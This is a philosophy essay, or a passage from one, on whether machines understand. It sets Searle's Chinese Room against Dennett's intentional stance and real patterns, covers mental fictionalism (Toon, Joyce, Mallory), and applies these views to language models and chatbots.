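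If swapping the features in this experiment had made no difference, or had produced gibberish, functionalists would have had to admit that the model lacked the organisation they were looking for. The result doesn't affect Searle's argument either way, because he grants the program any functional organisation his opponents propose.

If a machine with the right functional organisation still lacks something, it lacks a non-functional property, one that can differ between two systems with the same functional organisation. Suppose a Chinese speaker had this property and a machine with exactly her organisation did not. Every part of one would have a counterpart in the other, and making the same swap in both would change their answers in the same way. They would also make the same mistakes about haiku, so evidence that a model misuses a concept doesn't support Searle, nor would a perfect score refute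 him.

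## Is understanding only a useful way of describing a system?

Daniel Dennett thinks that when we say something understands, believes or wants, we are describing it in a way that lets us predict what it will do. In his view, if the description works well enough, there is no further fact about whether the thing really understands. So he doesn't believe that a machine could have the right organisation and still lack some hidden property that real understanding requires.

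### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explains the idea with a chess-playing computer. Suppose you have left your rook undefended and want to predict the computer's next move.

In principle, you could predict the machine's move from the laws of physics and the electrical state of every circuit. Dennett calls this the physical stance. The calculation would be hopelessly long, so people mostly take this stance when something goes wrong, as when they predict that the machine won't play because it isn't plugged in.

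You could instead work from the program, which Dennett calls taking the design stance. You assume the circuits work and follow the program's instructions yourself. If the program gives each legal move a score and picks the highest, you calculate the scores. This is easier than calculating the physics but still takes a lot of work, and Dennett wrote that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

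You could also predict a chess computer's move by asking what a sensible player would do. You treat the computer as knowing where the pieces are and wanting to win. Taking a free rook helps it win, so you predict that it will take the rook. This is the intentional stance. The prediction takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the circuits or the program. It will fail if the program has a weakness that its designers overlooked, and sometimes several moves look equally good. But usually only about half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit, so the stance rules out most moves even when it doesn't identify a single best one.

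In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer *really* believed anything. He wrote that your predictions will be the same whether you call what you attribute to it beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". He also said that something is an intentional system only relative to the way somebody tries to predict what it does. This view is instrumentalism, which holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs or understanding to a system because doing so helps us predict and explain what it does.

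### From a useful tool to a real pattern

Dennett describes the intentional stance as one we can choose whether to adopt, which seems to make belief depend on who is looking. This has drawn a lot of criticism, much of it intemperate according to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Dennett (1981) therefore made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, arguing that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

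Dennett does not count everything we can describe as having beliefs as a believer. We could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he excludes it because we already knew what it would do and picked the beliefs to fit, so the description added no predictive power.

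The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder case, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do by tracking particles. They don't need the intentional stance, so perhaps we are not believers from their point of view. Dennett answers that they would be missing an objective pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with many other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way.

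Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says what makes a pattern real. Imagine a picture of five black bars, printed as ten rows of ninety dots. To send someone an exact copy, you could list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Or you could say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and add a list of the dots that the printer got wrong. The pattern is real if a description of this kind is shorter than the full list. How much it saves depends on the number of errors. With the most efficient code, recording the errors takes on average:

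| Share of dots printed wrongly | Bits needed to record the errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 422 |
| 1 in 4 | 730 |
| 1 in 2 | 900 |

When half the dots are wrong, the picture is indistinguishable from random dots, and mentioning the bars doesn't make a description of it any shorter. With fewer errors, the bars are a real pattern, even though "five black bars" doesn't describe the picture exactly.

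Dennett then describes a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours switched on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. In principle, engineers could build a computer out of these cells. It would need about 10^13 of them, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were one millimetre wide. If this computer played chess, you could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times, or by working out its best move in your head.

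So Dennett now holds that beliefs are as real as the patterns we pick out when we attribute them. He calls this a mild realism, though at the end of the paper he declines to call it either realism or instrumentalism because he finds the view clearer than either label. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that it remains unclear how far he is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test. If a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to translate the system's states into the pattern. This test would exclude Searle's wall, because the table matching the wall's states to WordStar's gets longer with every step.

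### The room from outside and from inside

Searle's opponents needed an account of understanding before they could show that the room has any, and Dennett's gives them one. Suppose a woman outside the room hands in the story of the burnt hamburger and asks in Chinese whether the man ate it. She assumes that whoever is inside can read Chinese, knows about restaurants and wants to answer truthfully, so she expects an answer that means "no". If she can keep predicting the answers this way, and no other method available to her would work nearly as well, then the room understands Chinese in the only sense that Dennett recognises.

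The man inside can make more exact predictions than the woman can, because he can work out every character from the rule book. The room might have answered "No, he didn't" or "He left without touching it", and either would have satisfied her equally. But the man, like the Martians, has no idea what those two strings of shapes have in common.

This doesn't mean that the man understands Chinese. If we take the intentional stance towards him, we predict his behavior best by supposing that he reads English, wants to follow the rules and can't read Chinese. That is why he stays where he is when someone tells him in Chinese that his house is on fire. Dennett allows that objective patterns can coexist, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

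Searle pointed out that someone could read the characters in the room as chess moves or stock-market predictions. But the woman uses her interpretation to predict what comes out next, and someone who read the characters as stock-market predictions would soon predict wrongly. Dennett borrows John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to make sense under two unrelated decodings.

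A more serious problem is Blockhead, the imaginary machine with a stored reply to everything. We could predict its replies by supposing that it understood us, so Dennett's thesis seems to imply that it does. Dennett can reply that we will never meet such a machine, because its list of replies would be impossibly long. This gives us a good reason to infer suitable inner workings when such predictions succeed. But if Blockhead were possible, the thesis would still count it as a believer, and anyone who finds this unacceptable has to add a condition about inner workings. Predictability would then be very good evidence of understanding, but not all there is to it.

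### A drinks machine in Panama

Searle would say that the room has only derived intentionality, because the woman supplies the meaning. Dennett replies that all intentionality is derived, including ours.

His example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When you insert one, the machine goes into a state we can call Q, which means "this is a quarter". Occasionally a worthless metal disc also triggers Q, and we say the machine has made a mistake. But the disc triggers Q by the same laws of physics as a quarter does. It counts as a mistake only because people built the machine to detect quarters.

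Now suppose the machine is moved to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 had the same size, weight and metal as American quarters, since American mints struck them from the same stock. If a Panamanian company chooses the machine because it can detect these coins, Q comes to mean "this is a quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that if the machine arrived by accident, its state would mean nothing until somebody found a use for it.

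Searle can accept all this, because he already thinks that the states of such machines mean only what we take them to mean. But Dennett thinks the same principles apply to people. He imagines someone who wants to see the year 2401 and builds a robot to look after her hibernating body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, so it must make its own plans, some of which might go against its builder's interests. Dennett argues that if we say the robot has only derived intentionality because she built it to serve her purposes, we should say the same about ourselves, since natural selection produced us as "survival machines" for our genes, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase.

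This argument doesn't show that our intentionality is derived in Searle's sense. A written sentence gets its meaning from somebody's thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett insists. He says it can still select something for a reason, as it selected hearts because they pump blood and not because of the rhythm of their beating. If that is enough to give a state meaning, meaning can arise without anybody's prior thoughts, and Searle could call the result original intentionality with an evolutionary history.

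Dennett's example shows that the fact that someone designed the robot is a poor reason to deny that it understands anything. It also supports his claim that meaning is sometimes indeterminate. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say that the signal from its eye meant "fly" and was wrong, or that it meant "small dark moving thing" and was right. Dennett thinks that when both accounts of the signal's purpose fit equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. This is easy to accept about a frog, but Dennett applies it to people too. Searle would say that he knows what he means by "hamburger" whether or not anyone can work it out from his behaviour and history.

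### Hurricanes and thermostats

Searle argues that the difference between mental and non-mental things can't depend only on the observer. If it did, anyone would be free to treat people as non-mental and hurricanes as mental.

This is a good objection to what Dennett wrote in 1971, but not to his later view. Dennett says that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it works. If you treated a hurricane as an agent that wants the warm water that keeps it going, you would expect it to turn back before it reached land, and you would lose money betting on this. Believers in astrology also see patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them.

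Dennett's theory does give the observer some choice about which beliefs to attribute. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs of a woman called Ella in slightly different ways. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they disagree about particular cases, from whether she will order steak or lobster to whether she will take her own life. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there might be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. That is hard to accept when so much is at stake. But neither could predict her behaviour as well by supposing that she had no beliefs, so the choice doesn't extend to whether people, unlike hurricanes, have beliefs.

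Searle objects that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be false, because the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He says real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

Dennett accepts that a thermostat has very minimal beliefs. We might say it believes that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he adds that it has no concept of heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines engineers giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also let it choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, and its states become more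 definitely about heat. Dennett sees no "magic moment" when real belief begins.

This is a plausible account of how belief could come in degrees, but the scale needn't start with thermostats. "It turns the boiler off at 20 degrees" is as short as any description of what a thermostat believes and wants, and it predicts more precisely. For the chess program, though, reasoning about beliefs and goals takes far less work than following the program. We can exclude the thermostat without giving up the rest of Dennett's theory by saying that something has beliefs only when the intentional description is much shorter than the best description of its design. McCarthy, however, was less concerned with exact boundaries. He wrote in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that intentional concepts have meaning only in approximate theories, and he objected to critics who demand a precise ruling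 for every possible case.

### Real understanding and "as if" understanding

Searle later used the phrase "as if" intentionality for what we attribute to an automatic door when we say that it "knows" when to open. The door knows nothing, but in one respect it behaves as if it did. Searle insists that this isn't a kind of intentionality, just as a toy gun isn't a kind of gun.

Dennett agrees that some of these descriptions are only metaphors. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Still, he doesn't think we can draw a sharp line between such cases and real belief. He also argues that meaning has real effects. A "Free Lunch" sign will attract more people to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of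 its letters. Dennett says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power.

Searle can answer that the sign works because New Yorkers really understand English. But the room's answer also changes if you rewrite the Chinese story so that the customer enjoys his hamburger, and it stays the same if you only make the handwriting neater. So "as if" understanding also affects what happens, and Searle has to rely on consciousness or the brain's causal powers to distinguish it from real understanding.

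His objection still stands, because a description can give accurate predictions without being literally true. Sailors can find their position by treating the stars as fixed to a huge sphere that turns round the earth. This works because there is a real pattern in what they see, although there is no sphere. Similarly, the woman outside the room may have found a real pattern in its answers even if nothing in the room understands her.

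Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are points we calculate rather than parts we could find by cutting an object open. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that claims about such points are useful but strictly false, while Fred Dretske objected that the points are perfectly real. Dennett thinks a centre of gravity belongs in our theories because it is useful for describing real forces, unlike his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This is a reasonable way to decide which abstract objects to take seriously. But we already agree about the forces that a centre of gravity summarises, whereas Searle and Dennett disagree about whether a description of the room's behaviour leaves anything out. If it does, we could keep using the description but treat it as a kind of pretence.

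### Who interprets the interpreter?

Searle writes that any intentionality computers seem to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. This suggests a further objection to Dennett. If the room understands Chinese because the woman outside interprets it that way, her interpretation must mean something. If it means something only because a third person interprets her, that person also needs an interpreter, and so on without end. So it seems that somebody's thoughts must have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

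The objection mistakes what Dennett requires, since the room has to be interpretable but nobody has to interpret it. A chess position can contain a winning move that neither player notices. Similarly, Dennett says that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". But he also writes that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers". The problem would return if he meant that understanding depends on what somebody with understanding could recognise.

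Dennett can avoid an endless series of interpreters by letting a mechanism do the recognising. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, he takes from Turing the idea that something can be a perfect computing machine without knowing what arithmetic is. A machine could likewise predict an opponent's moves by calculating what a rational player would do, without understanding what it was doing. If so, the series can end with simple processes that nobody needs to interpret.

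It is harder for Dennett to explain how we know what we ourselves understand. The man in the room knows that he understands the English story, and he doesn't seem to discover this by predicting his own answers. Dennett denies that we have any special authority about what our thoughts mean. He could add that people's reports of what they understand are usually correct, which is also part of the pattern. For example, the man says that he can't read Chinese, and he behaves accordingly. This explains why we should trust him, but it doesn't cover the experience he has when he reads about the hamburger in English. Anyone who thinks that experience is part of understanding will say that Dennett has left out something essential.

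### Chatbots and encyclopaedias

People now take the intentional stance towards language models every day. If you ask a chatbot for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, you expect it to say "Austin" because you assume it knows the answer. You couldn't make this prediction by examining its billions of parameters.

However, you could also predict the contents of an encyclopaedia's entry on Texas by assuming that the entry is true, and nobody thinks an encyclopaedia knows anything. Dennett discusses a similar case, a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English. The sheikh possesses the information in one sense, but not in the way the chess computer must possess information to use it in choosing a move. Language models seem to be more like the chess computer. When researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's features for Texas with those for California, it answered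 "Sacramento". If you changed an encyclopaedia's entry on Dallas to place the city in California, every other entry would stay the same.

The stance also fails in ways that it rarely does with people. Someone who assumed that GPT-4o understood the rhyme scheme it had just explained would have predicted its poem wrongly. The same model also contradicted itself about many of its own examples. Dennett could treat these failures as noise, as he does with human lapses, but there would be a lot of it. A pattern with that much noise can still be real, just as the bars are still there when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but it doesn't make the description much shorter.

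On Dennett's theory, a language model understands something to the extent that we can predict its behavior by supposing that it does. On this view, the same model might understand state capitals much better than rhyme schemes, so there is no single answer to whether language models understand.

It may be even less clear what a model wants. We could suppose that it wants to help the user, or to continue the text in the most likely way. The two descriptions will often lead to the same prediction, but each may succeed where the other fails. If neither predicted better in the long run, Dennett would say, as he does about Ella, that no deeper fact makes one of them correct. Searle would say that both are metaphors and that the model wants nothing.

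## Can understanding be treated as a fiction?

If the woman outside the room can predict its answers by supposing that it understands Chinese, she may keep saying that it does without believing this is literally true. She would then be a fictionalist about the room's understanding. Drayson (2021) explains in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* that fictionalists think some talk that seems to state facts is a way of taking part in a pretence, and doesn't commit us to the existence of the things we mention.

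Sherlock Holmes never existed, so it is literally false that he lived in Baker Street. But the right answer in a quiz is still "Baker Street" rather than "Oxford Street", because that is what readers of the stories are meant to imagine. An answer can be right even if the author never wrote it down. In the stories, Holmes lives near Regent's Park, because the real Baker Street is near it. Other questions about a story may have no answer. Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, thinks it reasonable to say that Cinderella has five toes on each foot, but suspects that there is no fact about whether she has 46 chromosomes.

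Mental fictionalists think that talk about beliefs and desires is, or should be, like talk about Sherlock Holmes. Understanding a story involves having beliefs about it, so if beliefs are part of a fiction, understanding presumably is too.

### Keeping the words without the commitment

An error theorist about beliefs thinks that when we say "she believes the meat is burnt", we sincerely claim that she has a belief, and that we are wrong because there are no beliefs. Most of us take the same view of talk about witches. Paul and Patricia Churchland, who devised the luminous room, compare beliefs to the "vital force" that people once thought kept living things alive. Joyce uses "eliminativist" for someone who adds that we should give up most talk of beliefs, as biologists gave up talk of vital force.

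Fictionalists want to keep talking about understanding. Hermeneutic fictionalists claim that we have been pretending all along, so nobody made a mistake. Revolutionary fictionalists accept that people have been making false claims, and propose that we keep using the same sentences but only pretend to assert them.

| View | What "she believes the meat is burnt" is now | What to do with such talk |
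|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | A sincere but false claim | Drop most of it |
| Revolutionary fictionalism | A sincere but false claim | Turn it into a pretence |
| Hermeneutic fictionalism | Already a pretence | Keep it |
| Dennett's later view | A true claim about a real pattern | Keep it |

Joyce points out that Dennett, whom people often take for a fictionalist, is not one, because he thinks beliefs really exist as abstract things. Fictionalists agree with instrumentalists that talk of beliefs is useful, but they also make a claim about what we are doing, or should be doing, when we talk this way.

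Fictionalists disagree about what the pretence consists of. Some think that "Mary believes the meat is burnt" is short for "according to folk psychology, Mary believes the meat is burnt", where folk psychology is our everyday theory of why people act as they do. This longer sentence can be true. Others think the speaker isn't making a claim about anything, just as someone telling the story of Cinderella isn't making a claim about the story.

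The hermeneutic view sounds odd because hardly anyone feels that she is pretending when she talks about beliefs. Joyce replies that people can pretend without noticing. He suggests counting a speaker as pretending if she would take back what she said when questioned seriously enough. A plumber who calls a pipe fitting "male" would take it back at once if asked whether he meant it literally. But a waitress who says that a customer believed his hamburger was burnt would presumably insist that he really did, at least until a philosopher had argued with her. By this test, most people don't seem to be pretending when they talk about beliefs, which counts against the hermeneutic view but not against the proposal that they should start pretending.

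### Tom's inner notebook

The philosopher Adam Toon defends a version of the hermeneutic view in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He also explains it in "Fictionalism and intentionality", a chapter in *Mental Fictionalism* (2022), which he edited with Tamás Demeter and Ted Parent. The chapter adapts the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's myth about ancestors of ours who could speak, but only about how people behaved. One of them, Jones, suggested that people also have something like speech inside them. Sellars presents this as a new theory, but in Toon's version it is a metaphor, and Jones adds others, treating memory as an inner notebook and desire as an inner shopping list.

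Suppose we say that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03. According to Toon, we are pretending that Tom has an inner notebook with this time written in it. But the pretence is appropriate only if Tom behaves in certain ways, such as hurrying to the platform when he sees that it is 12.02 and saying "12.03" when you ask him about the train. If he strolled to the waiting room instead, what we said about him would be false. In the same way, "George's money troubles are a heavy burden" is false if George has just won the lottery, even though it doesn't mean that he is literally carrying anything.

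Toon thinks the notebook is fictional but the pattern in Tom's behaviour is real, and that Tom would have his belief even if nobody ever described him. So he isn't claiming that people have no minds. This is close to Dennett's view, but the two disagree about language. Dennett puts all meaning on a single scale that starts with thermostats. Toon thinks words have a different kind of meaning, which comes from social rules for using them, and that we talk about people's heads as if they contained words. Searle thinks the reverse, that written words get their meaning from thoughts.

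Toon's account applies clearly to the man in the room, who behaves as if he had notes in his head about the English story but not about the Chinese one. It applies less clearly to the whole room. Toon says that the notebook metaphor fits a dog that knows where it lives, because it helps you guess where the dog will go if it gets lost, but that the fit is imperfect because the dog can't tell you its address. The room has the opposite limitation, since it can give you an address but can't go there.

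### Is the notebook really a fiction?

Toon calls inner representations fictional mainly because he thinks the idea of them makes no sense if taken literally. Maps and sentences represent things through social conventions, and nothing inside a skull follows a convention. In *Inner World as a Useful Fiction* (2023), an interview with Mölder, he adds that asking whether a belief is on the left or right side of your skull would be as silly as asking which shoulder a resentful man has his chip on.

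The silliness of the question doesn't show that understanding is a fiction. It is equally silly to ask which room of a house the mortgage is in, but a mortgage is not a fiction. Toon's point about conventions is also doubtful. Tree rings record a tree's age without any convention, and causal and historical theories of meaning try to explain in a similar way how a state of a brain or a machine could be about something. Toon accepts that such a theory might succeed, though he doubts that the states it described would count as beliefs. If such a theory is possible, we can't dismiss inner representations as nonsense.

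Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2020), in *Folk Stories*, question whether make-believe adds anything to Toon's account. Toon takes his model from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who discusses games of pretence that teach us about the real objects in them. If you think of Italy as a boot, you can work out where Crotone is when someone tells you it is on the arch. Italy's shape makes it a good picture of a boot, and seeing it as one draws your attention to that shape. But it is hard to say what we notice about a woman looking at a plate when we treat her as a picture of someone with a belief about the plate. Perhaps we only compare her with someone reading from a notebook, which needn't involve any fiction.

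Demeter has a different account. As Bourne and Caddick Bourne describe it, we talk about beliefs and desires mainly to share our feelings about people and so get along with one another. If you tell a friend that the customer "thought he was being cheated", you are inviting her to feel about him as you do. This may be true of gossip, but it is less convincing for Tom, because you can use his belief to work out when he will run for the platform, whatever you feel about him.

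*Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, a 2025 reply to Toon, argues that people talked about states such as beliefs long before anyone had the concept of a mind. If so, we don't have to picture a private inner world, and it is also hard to maintain that everyone who has ever talked about beliefs was pretending that such a world exists.

### A fiction about machines

Someone could hold that understanding is a fiction when we attribute it to a machine but not when we attribute it to a person. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a similar position about what chatbots say. He starts from theories on which their words mean nothing, because chatbots lack the intentions that meaning requires and don't follow the conventions of a language. Yet people learn from chatbots, as when someone asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and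 it answers "Ouagadougou". Mallory concludes that the answer is literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful", which is to say meaningful within a game we play in which somebody has spoken to us.

This somebody is a character, not the software. ELIZA's psychiatrist was called DOCTOR, and Weizenbaum compared the program's script to the rules an actor might use to improvise. Siri can remain the same character while engineers replace the software, much as a part in a play can pass from one actor to another. The program doesn't have to know that it is playing a role, just as a doll doesn't have to intend to represent a baby for a child to play with it as one.

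Mallory uses this idea to reinterpret the secretary who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought people who became attached to DOCTOR were deluded. But Mallory suggests that if the secretary had truly believed she was talking to a new form of life, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

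Neuroscience News' later *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* makes a similar observation about companion chatbots. It describes people who become deeply attached to a chatbot but don't hesitate to wipe its memory, and attributes this to their recognising the relationship as make-believe. But a user might also see no harm in wiping the chatbot's memory if she sincerely believed that it understood her but felt nothing. So her lack of guilt suggests that she doesn't think it can suffer, but tells us little about whether she thinks it understands. The same is true of Weizenbaum's secretary.

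A person can learn from a machine without being deluded or pretending. Mallory argues that even someone using a pocket calculator plays a game in which it answers questions. But a person who reads the time from a sundial isn't pretending that it has told her anything. The numerals mean hours because people agreed to use them that way, and the shadow falls in the right place because of how someone built the dial. We can explain what we learn from Siri in the same way. This would also explain why Siri is a more reliable source of information about Burkina Faso than a Ouija board, although people can pretend to converse with either.

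Searle could accept a fiction that covered only machines, since he already regards talk of what an automatic door "knows" as harmless metaphor. But Mallory's argument gives Searle no new support, because it assumes that chatbots' words are meaningless. Anyone who agrees with Mandelkern and Linzen that those words may refer to things through the history of their use will reject that assumption. Mallory also limits his claim to the chatbots of his time and sets aside the question of whether the networks behind them contain representations. Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku addressed that question, and their results don't depend on whether people treat chatbots' understanding as a fiction.

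In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher recommends treating AI systems that act for people as moral agents, accountable for what they do, only within a fiction. He thinks they aren't really either, and he wants developers to make it clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual. This is sensible advice if he is right about the systems, but an AI agent, unlike Sherlock Holmes, can do real things such as deleting a file, and a real person will have to answer for them.

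Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss critics who fear that users may become emotionally dependent on chatbots that respond to their feelings if they treat the chatbots as real people. Calling the relationship a game doesn't remove this danger, because people can also become dependent on games.

### A fiction about everyone

Mental fictionalists such as Toon treat people's understanding as a fiction too. Searle can't accept this, because his argument starts from the contrast between the man's real understanding of English and his failure to understand Chinese.

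Suppose first that the fictionalist is an error theorist, who thinks that nobody literally believes or understands anything. Then Searle is right that the computer understands nothing, but he also understands nothing when he reads English. Strong AI is false too, since its supporters claim that computers literally understand.

On Toon's view, the man's English differs from his Chinese only in what he does and would do with each. A robot that did in Chinese everything the man does in English would understand Chinese in the same sense as he understands English, so Searle could no longer say that it lacked real understanding. Anyone who gives this answer to Searle has to show that we can coherently treat our own understanding as a fiction.

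### Can you pretend without understanding?

The most familiar charge against mental fictionalism is that it refutes itself. Philosophers first made a similar charge against eliminativists, because someone who argues that there are no beliefs seems to be expressing a belief and asking us to share it. Joyce cites Paul Boghossian (1990) among those who accused eliminativists of "cognitive suicide".

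Patricia Churchland answered with a parody in which a believer in vital force says his opponent must be wrong, because if she had no vital force she would be dead, and dead people can't argue. He has assumed that life requires vital force. Similarly, the critic assumes that making a claim requires a belief, whereas an eliminativist thinks it requires only certain events in the brain.

Joyce thinks this reply works for eliminativists but isn't enough for fictionalists. Eliminativists say only that there are no beliefs. Fictionalists also tell us to make believe that there are, and make-believe seems to be a state of mind of the kind they deny. The charge is just as serious for fictionalism about understanding, because it seems you can't pretend something unless you understand what you are pretending.

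Joyce's own answer is that words such as "make-believe" can stand in for brain states we don't yet have names for. There were no witches, but the women accused of witchcraft may still have had something in common, such as threatening the men in charge. Likewise, there may be one kind of brain state that we call belief and another that we call make-believe, even if neither deserves the name. The fictionalist can then recommend the second kind. Joyce admits that, strictly speaking, this gives up fictionalism as it is usually stated and keeps only something in the same spirit.

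Bourne and Caddick Bourne suggest that fictionalists could place their own theory inside the fiction, as a character in a novel might announce that she is in one. They don't claim to have worked this out. A character's announcement doesn't explain how the novel came to mean anything, and the fictionalist would still need to explain how we can take part in the fiction.

Toon gives a better reply, arguing that pretending is a public activity with rules and doesn't require any particular state of mind. An actor at the end of a long tour of *An Inspector Calls* may spend the performance thinking about his weekend, but he is still pretending to be the inspector. We can extend the example to a man who knows no Chinese and learns a part in a Chinese play by sound alone. He would still be playing that character, although he understood none of his lines.

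However, he would be playing the part only because other people know what the play is about. Toon has to explain their knowledge without appealing to thoughts that already have the content of the play. He suggests that rules can arise among creatures who tend to copy one another, reward those who conform and punish those who don't, so that some sounds come to have a correct use. He only sketches this theory, and he says in the interview that relying on such a theory of meaning is the disadvantage he feels most strongly. The theory would keep his view from refuting itself, but he has no other account of pretence if it fails.

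### Why does the fiction work?

We often predict where people will go from the beliefs we attribute to them, but nobody uses the Holmes stories to predict real burglaries. The obvious explanation for why our predictions succeed is that people really have the inner states we attribute to them. *Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025), a commentary on Toon's book, describes the success of our everyday psychology as mysterious.

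Toon replies that false assumptions often give good predictions. A physicist may treat the weight on a pendulum as having no size at all, although no real weight is like this. Take a pendulum one metre long, with a ball two centimetres in radius on a very light rod. Treating the ball as a point makes the calculated time of each swing too short by a fraction of about

0.02² ÷ (5 × 1²) = 0.00008,

which adds up to seven seconds a day. The prediction is excellent, and nobody concludes from this that the ball is a point.

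But this example also shows what is missing from Toon's answer. We can use the same formula to explain why the fiction about the pendulum works, because it shows that the size of the ball hardly matters when the rod is much longer than the ball is wide. Toon says that talk of inner notebooks works because it picks out real patterns in behaviour, but he doesn't explain why people behave as if they had notebooks. Scientists might find that Tom hurries to the platform because of a lasting brain state that records the time of the train, and that changing this state would make him catch a different train. They would then have explained why the fiction works by finding something very like the notebook.

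Researchers have found features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku that help to explain why we can predict its answers by pretending that it knows where Dallas is. The features are real, although calling them knowledge may be going too far.

### The man's own English

Fictionalism seems least believable when we apply it to ourselves. The man in the room doesn't appear to be pretending to understand English. *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be?* (Wright, 2002) begins with the thought that if you can't lucidly doubt that you exist as a thinking thing, you can't lucidly doubt that the states that make you a thinker are real either. Wright includes among these states the kinds of belief and desire involved in pursuing a goal.

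This is a serious problem for a fictionalist who says there are no beliefs. It is less serious for Toon, who accepts that people have beliefs and denies only that they have representations inside them. You can be certain that you believe something without being certain what your belief consists in, just as people knew they were in pain before anyone knew about nerves.

Toon also denies that we observe our own thoughts directly. He tells Mölder that we feel sensations such as pain, but have to interpret our sensations and behaviour to find out what we believe. If you walk into a car park and feel surprised at an empty space, your surprise is a good sign that you believed you had parked there. The experience of understanding a sentence could be a sign of the same kind. On this view, the man really has the experience when he reads about the hamburger in English, and it is a usually reliable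 sign that he will be able to answer questions about the story.

The feeling of having understood something can mislead. Most readers have finished a page feeling that they followed it, then found that they couldn't say what happened. They conclude that they hadn't understood it, so they don't treat the feeling as enough. But the car park example is unusual, because the driver learns what she believed only when something goes wrong. When the man reads that the hamburger arrived burnt, he doesn't seem to need a clue to know what he has understood, and Toon hasn't shown that he is interpreting one.
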